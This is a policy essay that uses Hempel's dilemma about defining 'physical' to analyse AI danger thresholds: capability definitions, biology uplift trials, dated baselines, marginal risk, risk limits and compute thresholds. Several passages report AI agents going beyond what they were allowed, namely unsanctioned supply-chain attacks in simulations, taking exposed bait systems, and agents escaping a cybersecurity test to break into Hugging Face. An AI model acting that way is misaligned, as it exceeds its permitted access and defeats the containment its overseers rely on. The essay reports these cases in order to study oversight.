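Philosophers have tried the same device on "physical", proposing that a property is physical if present physics includes it or a sufficiently similar property. Stoljar objects that this works only because the proposal doesn't specify how the properties must be similar. The definition wrongly excludes impetus if impetus is not similar enough. If it is, then it must share some feature with the properties of present physics, and the definition was supposed to tell us what that feature is.

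OpenAI gives part of an answer by mentioning high mortality and ease of transmission. But a disease can be high on one and low on the other. Suppose that one disease infects a million people and kills 30% of them, while another infects 100 million and kills 1%. The first kills 300,000 people and the second kills a million. Whether the second counts as comparable depends on whether we look at the share of patients who die or the number of deaths. The standard of comparison is also mixed, since the CDC's top group includes anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person. And a crop disease could cause a famine without infecting people.

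OpenAI could avoid the problem by directly stating the respect in which the comparison should hold, perhaps as an expected number of deaths. The comparison would then only illustrate the definition. That may be its best use, since an example can help evaluators understand a definition even if it can't replace one.

### Outcomes that nobody has named

The comparison with Stoljar's solution is less encouraging for dangers that nobody has thought of. If we knew what makes a theory physical, we could apply the answer to theories that nobody has invented yet, because all physical theories would belong to one kind. Dangerous outcomes have little in common except that they are very harmful, so OpenAI has to describe a separate one for each area it tracks.

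A single threshold for every kind of catastrophe would run into D2. The more generally a developer describes an outcome, the more cases the description covers, but the harder the outcome is to test for. "Breaks into hardened systems" is a good compromise because it is general enough to include attacks nobody has invented yet and specific enough to test in a laboratory, but not every danger will have a description like that.

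Capability thresholds can also miss dangers that come from how a model behaves. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with something the target relies on, such as software it installs.) OpenAI had found the opposite in a different test, which gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left other systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Neither result affects whether Astra is at Critical, because the threshold covers what a model can do, and these tests measured what it does without permission.

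OpenAI had seen what such behaviour could lead to shortly before it announced its concerns about Astra, when agents running another model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 framework mentioned that a model with strong hacking abilities might get past its sandbox. But at the High capability level, it required safeguards against a misaligned model only for large-scale internal deployment, so the requirement did not yet apply to these agents, which were still being tested.

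## Measuring added danger against a fixed past date

People made biological weapons long before AI, so a threshold for this danger has to separate what a model adds from what people could have done anyway. OpenAI does this with a dated baseline, the tools available in a named past year. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI chose 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. It uses 2024 for its AI self-improvement thresholds, and Anthropic gives 2023 as an example in its threshold for new weapons.

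### Old physics and old tools

Stoljar's point that we know what nineteenth-century physics contains helps explain the appeal of a past date. He adds in *Hempel's Dilemma* that if physicalism were the claim that everything depends on the properties in that physics, we would know perfectly well what it meant.

We would also know that physicalism, so defined, was false, which is why no physicalist wants this definition. A dated baseline avoids that problem because nobody expects the tools of 2021 to include every danger. They only provide a zero point, as the freezing point of water does on the Celsius scale. Later discoveries may change our estimate of what a novice could have done with those tools, but not which tools existed.

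A date can't define a danger by itself. OpenAI still has to say who is using the model and what they might do with it. The date also doesn't determine how much help is too much. OpenAI sets that threshold at "meaningful" assistance without giving a figure.

The choice between 2021 and 2023 may not matter much for known threats. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants. GPT-4, one of the best models of 2023, gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. RAND, a policy research organisation, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model. These results are a poorer guide to Anthropic's threshold, which concerns weapons that don't exist yet.

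### How an uplift trial works

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that uplift can be beneficial as well as dangerous. Researchers can measure both kinds in the same way. In a randomised controlled trial, the method used to test new medicines, they randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task, and compare the two groups' success rates. Without random assignment, the more capable people might choose to use the model, and their success would make it look more helpful than it was.

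*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. All received four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 got access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 got the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

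Participants worked in the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. They were given goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, and had to choose the methods and materials themselves. To succeed on the main outcome, a participant had to grow the cells, assemble two pieces of DNA correctly and produce a harmless virus. The researchers registered this outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick the most striking result afterwards. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

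Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

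Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is some evidence against a very large effect, at least for those models and users.

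Anthropic was probably referring to this wet-lab trial, which it did not name, when it called its evidence ambiguous. Anthropic staff helped design and run the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly funded it.

Earlier laboratory trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten, whose results tended to favour the group with AI but which was too small to be conclusive.

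### Better answers and better plans

Novices gain much more from models when they work only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. On the virology test that Anthropic also uses, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the experts' average, while those without scored 5.1%.

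The participants used some of the same models as those in the laboratory trial, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models probably don't explain the gap. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In their trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image for help. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

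Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against taking much comfort from the difficulty of hands-on work. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case is weak evidence about viruses, but the laboratory trial supports them on one point. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet for help, although this was supposed to depend on skills learned from a mentor.

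Anthropic has tested something in between, the ability to plan an attack. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic, plans written using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, while the control group scored 25%. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, just below the 2.8 times at which Anthropic would require stronger safeguards. The difference is too small to be reassuring, because a score of 70% would have reached the threshold and Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points either way on the 63%. However, every participant made errors that would make the plan fail. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

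The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies to report a human uplift trial, and that the trial's groups had only eight to ten people each. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still found only Anthropic running uplift trials with experts, and noted that outsiders could not replicate them.

Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6. It now saves these expensive trials for weaker models that might need only lighter safeguards, since any model at least as capable as Opus 4 automatically gets the stronger ones. This is a sensible way to assign safeguards, but it means the trials no longer show how quickly uplift is growing in the best models.

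### Models that arrive before the trial ends

Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result can't be attributed to any single model. Hong and colleagues published it the following February. Anthropic said its evidence remained ambiguous partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they are complete.

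A dated baseline solves half of this problem, because the estimate of what novices can do without AI does not go out of date when the model does. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), counts this estimate among its main benefits, since experts had disagreed about it and later trials can build on it. But the estimate is rough. With five successes among 76 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. A later trial would also have different participants and perhaps a different laboratory, so its researchers would probably want a new control group.

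The same article proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests that developers run on every model are still a good guide. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is affordable for an AI company, but it took four people more than a year. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A company that has published a model's weights can't do that, because other people already have copies.

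### One model and two baselines

Suppose 15% of novices succeed at a dangerous task with a new model. Suppose also that 5% would have succeeded with the tools of 2021, and that 12% would succeed with today's tools, which include other companies' models.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Uplift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 15% | 10 points | About 110 |
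| Today's tools | 12% | 15% | 3 points | About 1,600 |

Only the baseline differs between the two rows. If the threshold were an uplift of 5 points, the model would be over it with one baseline and under it with the other. A developer whose baseline is whatever tools are currently available could get a model below the threshold just by waiting for its rivals to catch up.

A phrase like "compared with existing tools" therefore has the same problem as "current physics". What it refers to changes over time, so two models can get different verdicts because the developer tested them at different times.

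The last column shows the trial size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the uplift with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Moving the baseline makes the required trial about 15 times as large, so a developer that compares its model with today's tools will often find no significant uplift only because it can't recruit enough people.

Thresholds stated as ratios can also become impossible to reach if the control group improves. Anthropic's control group scored 25%, so a score of 70% would have reached the 2.8-fold threshold. If better tools had raised the control group's score to 40%, even a perfect plan would have scored only 2.5 times as high, below the threshold.

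### The trouble with going back to 2021

Researchers have to approximate 2021 conditions with a present-day control group. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to study, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion. The group also had access to videos and papers that had appeared since 2021.

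The participants are harder to replace. Someone who has used chatbots all through school may have learned a lot of biology from them, or may have become worse at finding things out without them. We don't know which effect is larger, so we can't simply correct for chatbot use.

Recreating the conditions of 2023 is no easier. Developers retire old models, and people have since found better ways to prompt the ones that remain. Anthropic would have to decide whether "the best AI models as of 2023" means those models as people used them then or as people could use them now. Anthropic's summary of its planning trial also leaves the baseline unclear. It says the control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, without saying whether they could use anyone else's. The Future of Life Institute describes the group as having only basic internet resources.

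Measuring against a fixed date also leaves out changes in defences. Suppose DNA suppliers get better at screening orders and stop two thirds of all attempts. In the example above, success with the new model falls from 15% to 5%, which is what novices could achieve in 2021 without it. The model still triples a novice's chances, but the overall danger is no greater than it was then. Defences can also get worse, and a small uplift would then matter more. Neither change could have shown up in the laboratory trial, because the researchers supplied the materials.

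Uplift also applies only when a model is helping a person. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology includes models that can make a biological threat without human intervention. No tool in 2021 could do that, so comparing a model with the tools of 2021 adds nothing to the description of the outcome. A fixed date can still be useful for some dangers that do not involve helping a person. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement compares the pace of AI progress with the pace in 2024, which works whether people or models are doing the research. But a past date does not help in judging whether a model would sabotage its developer.

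Even when a trial tests people, they may not be the relevant people. According to METR's article, the laboratory trial directly addressed only novices doing practical work, and trials of expert teams designing new weapons would be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define for something nobody has done before.

### What other developers have already released

Some developers prefer to ask how much danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. This added danger is usually called marginal risk. The question is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model today, because withholding the model may not protect anybody if a rival has published an equally capable one that anyone can download.

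Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this standard to Beam, the company's first open-weight model. The company gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model, but no group worked without AI. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

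Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Without a control group, the trial can't measure uplift over the tools of 2021, though scores were so close to zero that people without AI could hardly have done much worse. More seriously, a task that almost everyone fails is a poor way to compare two models. Beam had scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models and far above the 31% that Reflection AI uses as its expert reference. The low scores may also partly reflect refusals, which users can train out of an open-weight model.

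OpenAI lets marginal risk affect its safeguards but not its thresholds. If another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

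Anthropic's conditions apply when it judges that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry and wants to proceed partly because its own contribution is relatively low. It must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument that its contribution is relatively low plays a major role, the decision also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some board members.

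These conditions matter because marginal risk can make a large danger look like nobody's responsibility. Suppose 5% of novices would succeed without either of two companies' models, and 15% succeed with either one. If one company withdrew its model, novices could switch to the other, so each company can truthfully say its marginal risk is zero. Yet the two models together have tripled the success rate. A large increase can also build up over several releases. If five in a row each add 3 percentage points, the success rate rises from 5% to 20%, but each release's marginal risk is only 3 points.

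Anthropic tries to deal with this by also reporting absolute risk, which it defines as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. In the example, that measure would count the full 10 points. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low by both measures, so the choice between them didn't affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz was pleased that Anthropic's August report also covered both.

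OpenAI can keep its promise to stay more protective than a competitor while greatly weakening its own safeguards, as long as the competitor's are weaker still. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but if OpenAI measures the increase in risk from a world in which the competitor has already released its model, almost any further release will seem to add little.

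## Thresholds set by the amount of risk or by computing power

Thresholds for biology or hacking, however carefully worded, won't cover dangers in fields nobody thought to include. One way to close this gap is to base the threshold on a quantity that applies to every model, such as the number of deaths it is likely to cause or the amount of computing used to train it. Beenakker proposed a similar solution to Hempel's original dilemma.

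### What the universe could compute

Beenakker writes that a hundred years ago, the boundary between physics and metaphysics was the boundary between matter and spirit. This boundary avoids the dilemma because the amount of matter in the universe is finite and roughly known, whatever new kinds of matter physicists find. But it is in the wrong place, because physics describes light very well, and a particle of light has no mass.

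Beenakker keeps the strategy but replaces matter with computation, so that physics covers whatever a computer could work out within the universe's lifetime and metaphysics covers the rest. The laws of physics limit every computer. No signal can travel faster than light, erasing information always produces some heat, and a machine with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second, where h is Planck's constant. Today's machines fall far short of these limits, but no future machine can exceed them. The physicist Seth Lloyd treated the whole universe as a computer and estimated that it can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. Human-made computers had performed about 10³⁰ when Beenakker was writing.

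This approach is attractive because we only have to know that future discoveries in physics will stay within a limit we can calculate now, without guessing what they will be. The boundary would then be as clear as one based on current physics, but wouldn't have to move whenever physics changes.

However, the limit depends on current physics, specifically relativity, statistical mechanics and quantum mechanics, and a successor to any of these theories might change the number. Beenakker also assumes that the universe can perform only a finite amount of computation in its lifetime. He thinks most cosmologists would agree, but if they are wrong, there is no limit to what physics can cover and nothing is metaphysical.

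The limit is also so high that it excludes very little. Beenakker classes the immortal soul as metaphysical, after estimating that humanity has lost some 10⁴³ bits of information through death. But Lloyd estimates that the universe can store 10⁹⁰ bits, far more than would be needed to preserve that information. Beenakker rules out the soul not because of the limit but because we know of no mechanism by which the information could have survived. This argument relies on what current physics can explain, so it faces the first horn of the dilemma again.

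### Limits on risk

The most obvious threshold for AI is a risk threshold, which limits the probability and size of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk of killing any given member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator typically has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

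Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that limits on risk are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly concern what people want to avoid. A capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Capability thresholds may also allow far more risk in cybersecurity than in biology without anyone noticing, whereas a limit on expected deaths can be the same for both. Like a test score chosen beforehand, a risk limit also makes it harder for a company to rationalize releasing a finished model.

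Suppose that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 0.5% to 0.8%. The extra 0.3 percentage points, multiplied by 100,000 deaths, come to 300 expected deaths a year. This figure is the same whether the attacker uses a virus or shuts down a power grid, so a threshold based on it doesn't need to mention either. Koessler and colleagues advise measuring the increase in absolute terms, as above. In relative terms the increase is 60%, but so is a rise from 0.005% to 0.008%, which adds only three expected deaths a year.

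Whether 300 deaths a year is too many depends on which kind of limit we use. Many regulators limit the risk to any one person to one in a million per year. Spread over eight billion people, 300 deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 27 million per person, so the model would pass easily. But regulators often set separate limits for events that kill many people at once. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, British regulators of dangerous cargo consider a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. The model adds 30 times that probability for an attack that would kill 100 times as many people. Swiss regulators of tunnels and fixed installations set the limit at one in a billion.

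### Where the probabilities come from

It is hard to know whether the chance has risen from 0.5% to 0.8%, because there have been too few attacks of this kind to estimate it from past cases. Analysts have to rely on risk models and expert judgment instead. An uplift trial can measure how much more often people succeed with an AI model's help, but analysts also need to know how many people will try and how often somebody will stop them. Koessler and colleagues point out that no single organisation has all the relevant information, since companies know most about their models and governments hold the intelligence about attackers.

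The resulting estimates can be very rough. Anthropic's highest estimate of the risk from new biological and chemical weapons was 400 times its lowest. If our estimate of 0.3 points were equally uncertain, with each end of the range a factor of 20 away, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.015 to 6 points, or 15 to 6,000 expected deaths a year.

Even so, a rough estimate is sometimes good enough. The bottom of that range is still above 1 in 10,000, so a regulator using the British limit for dangerous cargo would find the risk unacceptable wherever in the range the true figure lay. A regulator whose limit was 100 expected deaths a year could not tell from the estimate whether the risk exceeded it.

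More seriously, the range covers only the paths to harm that analysts have included. To estimate a risk, they work out how likely each path in their threat models is. Koessler and colleagues say that mapping every path is extremely difficult for a technology with so many uses, and they suggest starting with a few important scenarios. If analysts leave a path out, they are in effect giving it a probability of zero. So we can define a risk threshold without listing the dangerous abilities, but we need something like that list to apply it. This is D2 again, since only complete knowledge would give the right probability.

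A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to different assessors, which should make it harder for any one of them to steer the total. But a company could also lower its figures by dividing the risk into smaller categories. American regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about as strict. If an AI company divided its risks into ten categories and applied the limit of 100 in a million to each, it could accept ten times the total risk.

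Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace the main routes to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit without more safeguards. It would then test whether its models had reached that level. Risk estimates could also inform release decisions directly, but only as one consideration among several. For instance, an estimate above the limit might oblige the developer to notify its board or run more tests.

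This is sensible, partly because outsiders would have time to challenge an estimate that a company made months before a release. But it doesn't make the estimate more complete, and the capability thresholds will also omit any route that the analysts missed.

### How much harm is severe

Any limit on risk also needs a definition of the harm. OpenAI's two frameworks define it differently, and the lower threshold, in the 2026 framework, matches California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. Under that law, catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would therefore meet California's threshold but fall far short of the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that count as severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

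Neither definition is a risk threshold, because neither includes a limit on probability. SB 53 covers risks that are foreseeable and material, but gives no number for "material". The word "foreseeable" also seems to exclude dangers that nobody could have predicted, which are the ones a numerical threshold was supposed to help with.

SB 53 also restricts how the harm can come about. The model must help somebody make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. These descriptions are broad, and the last one covers methods of escape that nobody has thought of yet. But they are still a fixed list, so the law would probably not cover a financial crash that began when thousands of AI traders reacted to the same false report, however much money people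 lost.

### Counting operations

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. This is only a presumption because the legal category depends on what the model can do, and the European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that category. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will.

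The company then has to evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These rules have applied since August 2025, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*). Its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

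*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations. Under California's SB 53, developers of models above that threshold must publish a report about each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Exceeding the threshold does not in itself stop a company from releasing its model.

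The great advantage of compute is that a company and its regulators can know how much a model will use before training starts, whereas a biology test requires a trained model. In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, Bas uses a simple method to calculate it, multiplying the computing power of the chips by the share of it in use and by the training time. Suppose a company plans to run 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of their maximum. Together they will perform 10¹⁹ operations per second, reaching the European threshold after a million seconds, or just under 12 days, and the Californian one after about 116 days.

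Outsiders can also check the figure. Bas suggests that auditors compare it with the company's budget and its records of chip use. Large data centres are hard to hide, and only a few companies make the chips.

A compute threshold and Beenakker's boundary are both numbers of operations, but only Beenakker's is set by the laws of physics, so no computer can exceed it. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations could still be dangerous, because the link between compute and danger is only a trend, and it has been changing.

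### How the link weakens

Bas listed nine large models in 2023, and only GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, was above the European threshold of 10²⁵. But researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Bas cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves every 5 to 13 months. Even at the slower rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 about 14 months later while staying below the threshold. If these rates had continued, a developer could match GPT-4 at the end of 2026 with between 4 × 10²² and 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

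On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and not just to more compute. He also gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example of what a 10²⁶ threshold alone had failed to cover.

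In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov wrote that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶, and that methods developed since then would produce an equally good model with a third of that. If he is right, Anthropic trained the model with clearly more computing power than the threshold, but an equally good one would now need only about the threshold amount.

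Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, weakens the link further. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an existing model of 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with its much larger R1 model. The small model scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model by trial and error, without examples from R1, it scored 47.0%. A count of the small model's own training operations would leave out the computing used to train R1.

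The EU's rule for companies that modify somebody else's model is also based on compute. According to Out-Law News, such a company takes on the duties for systemic risk if the modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ operations. Most modifications need far less than that, including ones that could make a model more dangerous.

Models can also improve after their main training, or by using more computing power when they answer. Most training consists of predicting text, and developers measure how well a model does this by its pretraining loss, where a lower number is better. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general ability:

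| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored far higher. It was trained with much more reinforcement learning, and it reasons at length before it answers. The table doesn't show how much each of these contributed. A regulator that looked only at pretraining would have worried most about GPT-4.5, which was less capable than either o1 or o3.

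These figures come from a debate about another way of limiting AI by a single quantity. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, one being that it does not reflect reinforcement learning at all (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to oaoage, he also warned that companies could shift the number by changing how they train or test, and that a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

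Users can also get more out of a finished model by running it repeatedly. If an AI agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of getting in at least once. The extra attempts require no training, so the count of training operations stays the same.

### Whether to raise the number or lower it

Europe and the United States are now debating changes in opposite directions. France and Germany have pushed to raise the threshold above 10²⁵ to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April it had not committed to a new figure, although tens of models were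 about to pass the existing one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold in American rules from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller companies. EconoTimes reported his remarks in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish's disclosure a few days later suggests that Sacks's figure for leading models is too high for much of Anthropic's range.

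Both sides have a point, because a fixed threshold errs in both directions. A growing number of ordinary models exceed it as chips get cheaper, while a growing number of capable models stay below it as training methods improve. Raising the threshold exempts some ordinary models but also more of the efficient, capable ones, and lowering it does the reverse. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the same trade-off between regulating fairly harmless models and missing dangerous ones.

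Bas recommended keeping the number out of the law and letting the Commission set and revise it. The AI Act contains a number, but the Commission can change it without new legislation. This addresses one worry about the second horn, because companies always know the current threshold, even if nobody knows what it will be in 2030. But to choose a better number, the Commission would need capability tests to find out how dangerous smaller models have become.

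Koessler and colleagues think compute should serve only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. This is much easier than deciding which models are dangerous, and many false alarms are acceptable. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody may ever examine it. Better algorithms and distillation mostly cause misses, so a compute filter needs a low threshold or a second way of catching models below it, such as the Commission's power to designate them.

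### What experts thought each threshold was for

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative helped to produce, asked 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Their answers ranged from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The survey found these average scores for the uses of different thresholds:

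| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should pick out models for closer examination | 0.68 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
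| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

Koessler and colleagues had recommended broadly the same division of roles. The main difference is that the experts were much keener on using risk thresholds to inform release decisions directly than on using them to set capability thresholds. This preference is a little surprising, since they also agreed that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

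The survey's agreement with Koessler and colleagues is weaker support than it might seem, because Jonas Schuett is an author of both papers. The survey also acknowledges that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The experts answered within weeks of the release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, before most of the evidence about reinforcement learning and efficient training had appeared.

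Respondents disagreed most about whether any threshold should depend on compute. On average, those from private companies slightly opposed using it even to select models for closer examination (−0.17), while the others supported this (0.79). Companies would have to pay for the extra scrutiny, which may explain some of the gap. But their staff may also have known sooner than outsiders how much they could achieve with less compute.

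## Requiring a developer to show that a capability is absent

A developer can manage without an exact line between safe and dangerous models if it decides in advance how to treat models it can't classify. It can make it a rule to apply stronger safeguards unless it shows, with enough confidence, that a model is below the threshold. Showing this is usually called ruling out the capability. OpenAI followed such a rule in its August 2026 statement on Astra, and Anthropic began building its policy around one in 2024.

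Some philosophers respond to Hempel's dilemma in a partly similar way, by leaving open what physics will eventually contain and specifying only what it must not contain.

### The physical as the non-mental

Philosophers call this strategy the *via negativa*, or negative way. In its simplest form, "physical" means "not mental", so nobody has to choose between present and future physics. *There IS a Question of Physicalism* (Dahan, 2019) describes a closely related proposal by the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others, that the physical is whatever a complete future physics describes, provided that this physics has no fundamental mental properties. Minds can still exist, but they must consist of things that are not themselves mental, as a traffic jam consists of cars.

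If physicists one day had to add minds to their list of the world's basic ingredients, physicalism would be false, not trivially true. Alyssa Ney, who also proposed treating physicalism as an oath, likewise argued that dualists would know they had been right all along.

Dahan thinks physicalists can't tell physicists what to discover. Materialists once assumed that physics dealt only with matter, and they had to rename their view when physicists found forces and fields. Dahan therefore restricts how the laws of physics apply instead of what they mention. Dahan divides all large-scale objects into those without mental properties, such as tables and hurricanes, and those with them, such as people, and defines physicalism as the claim that the laws of complete physics are the same for both groups. Dahan's refutation condition is that physicalism is false if some of those laws turn out to apply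 to only one group.

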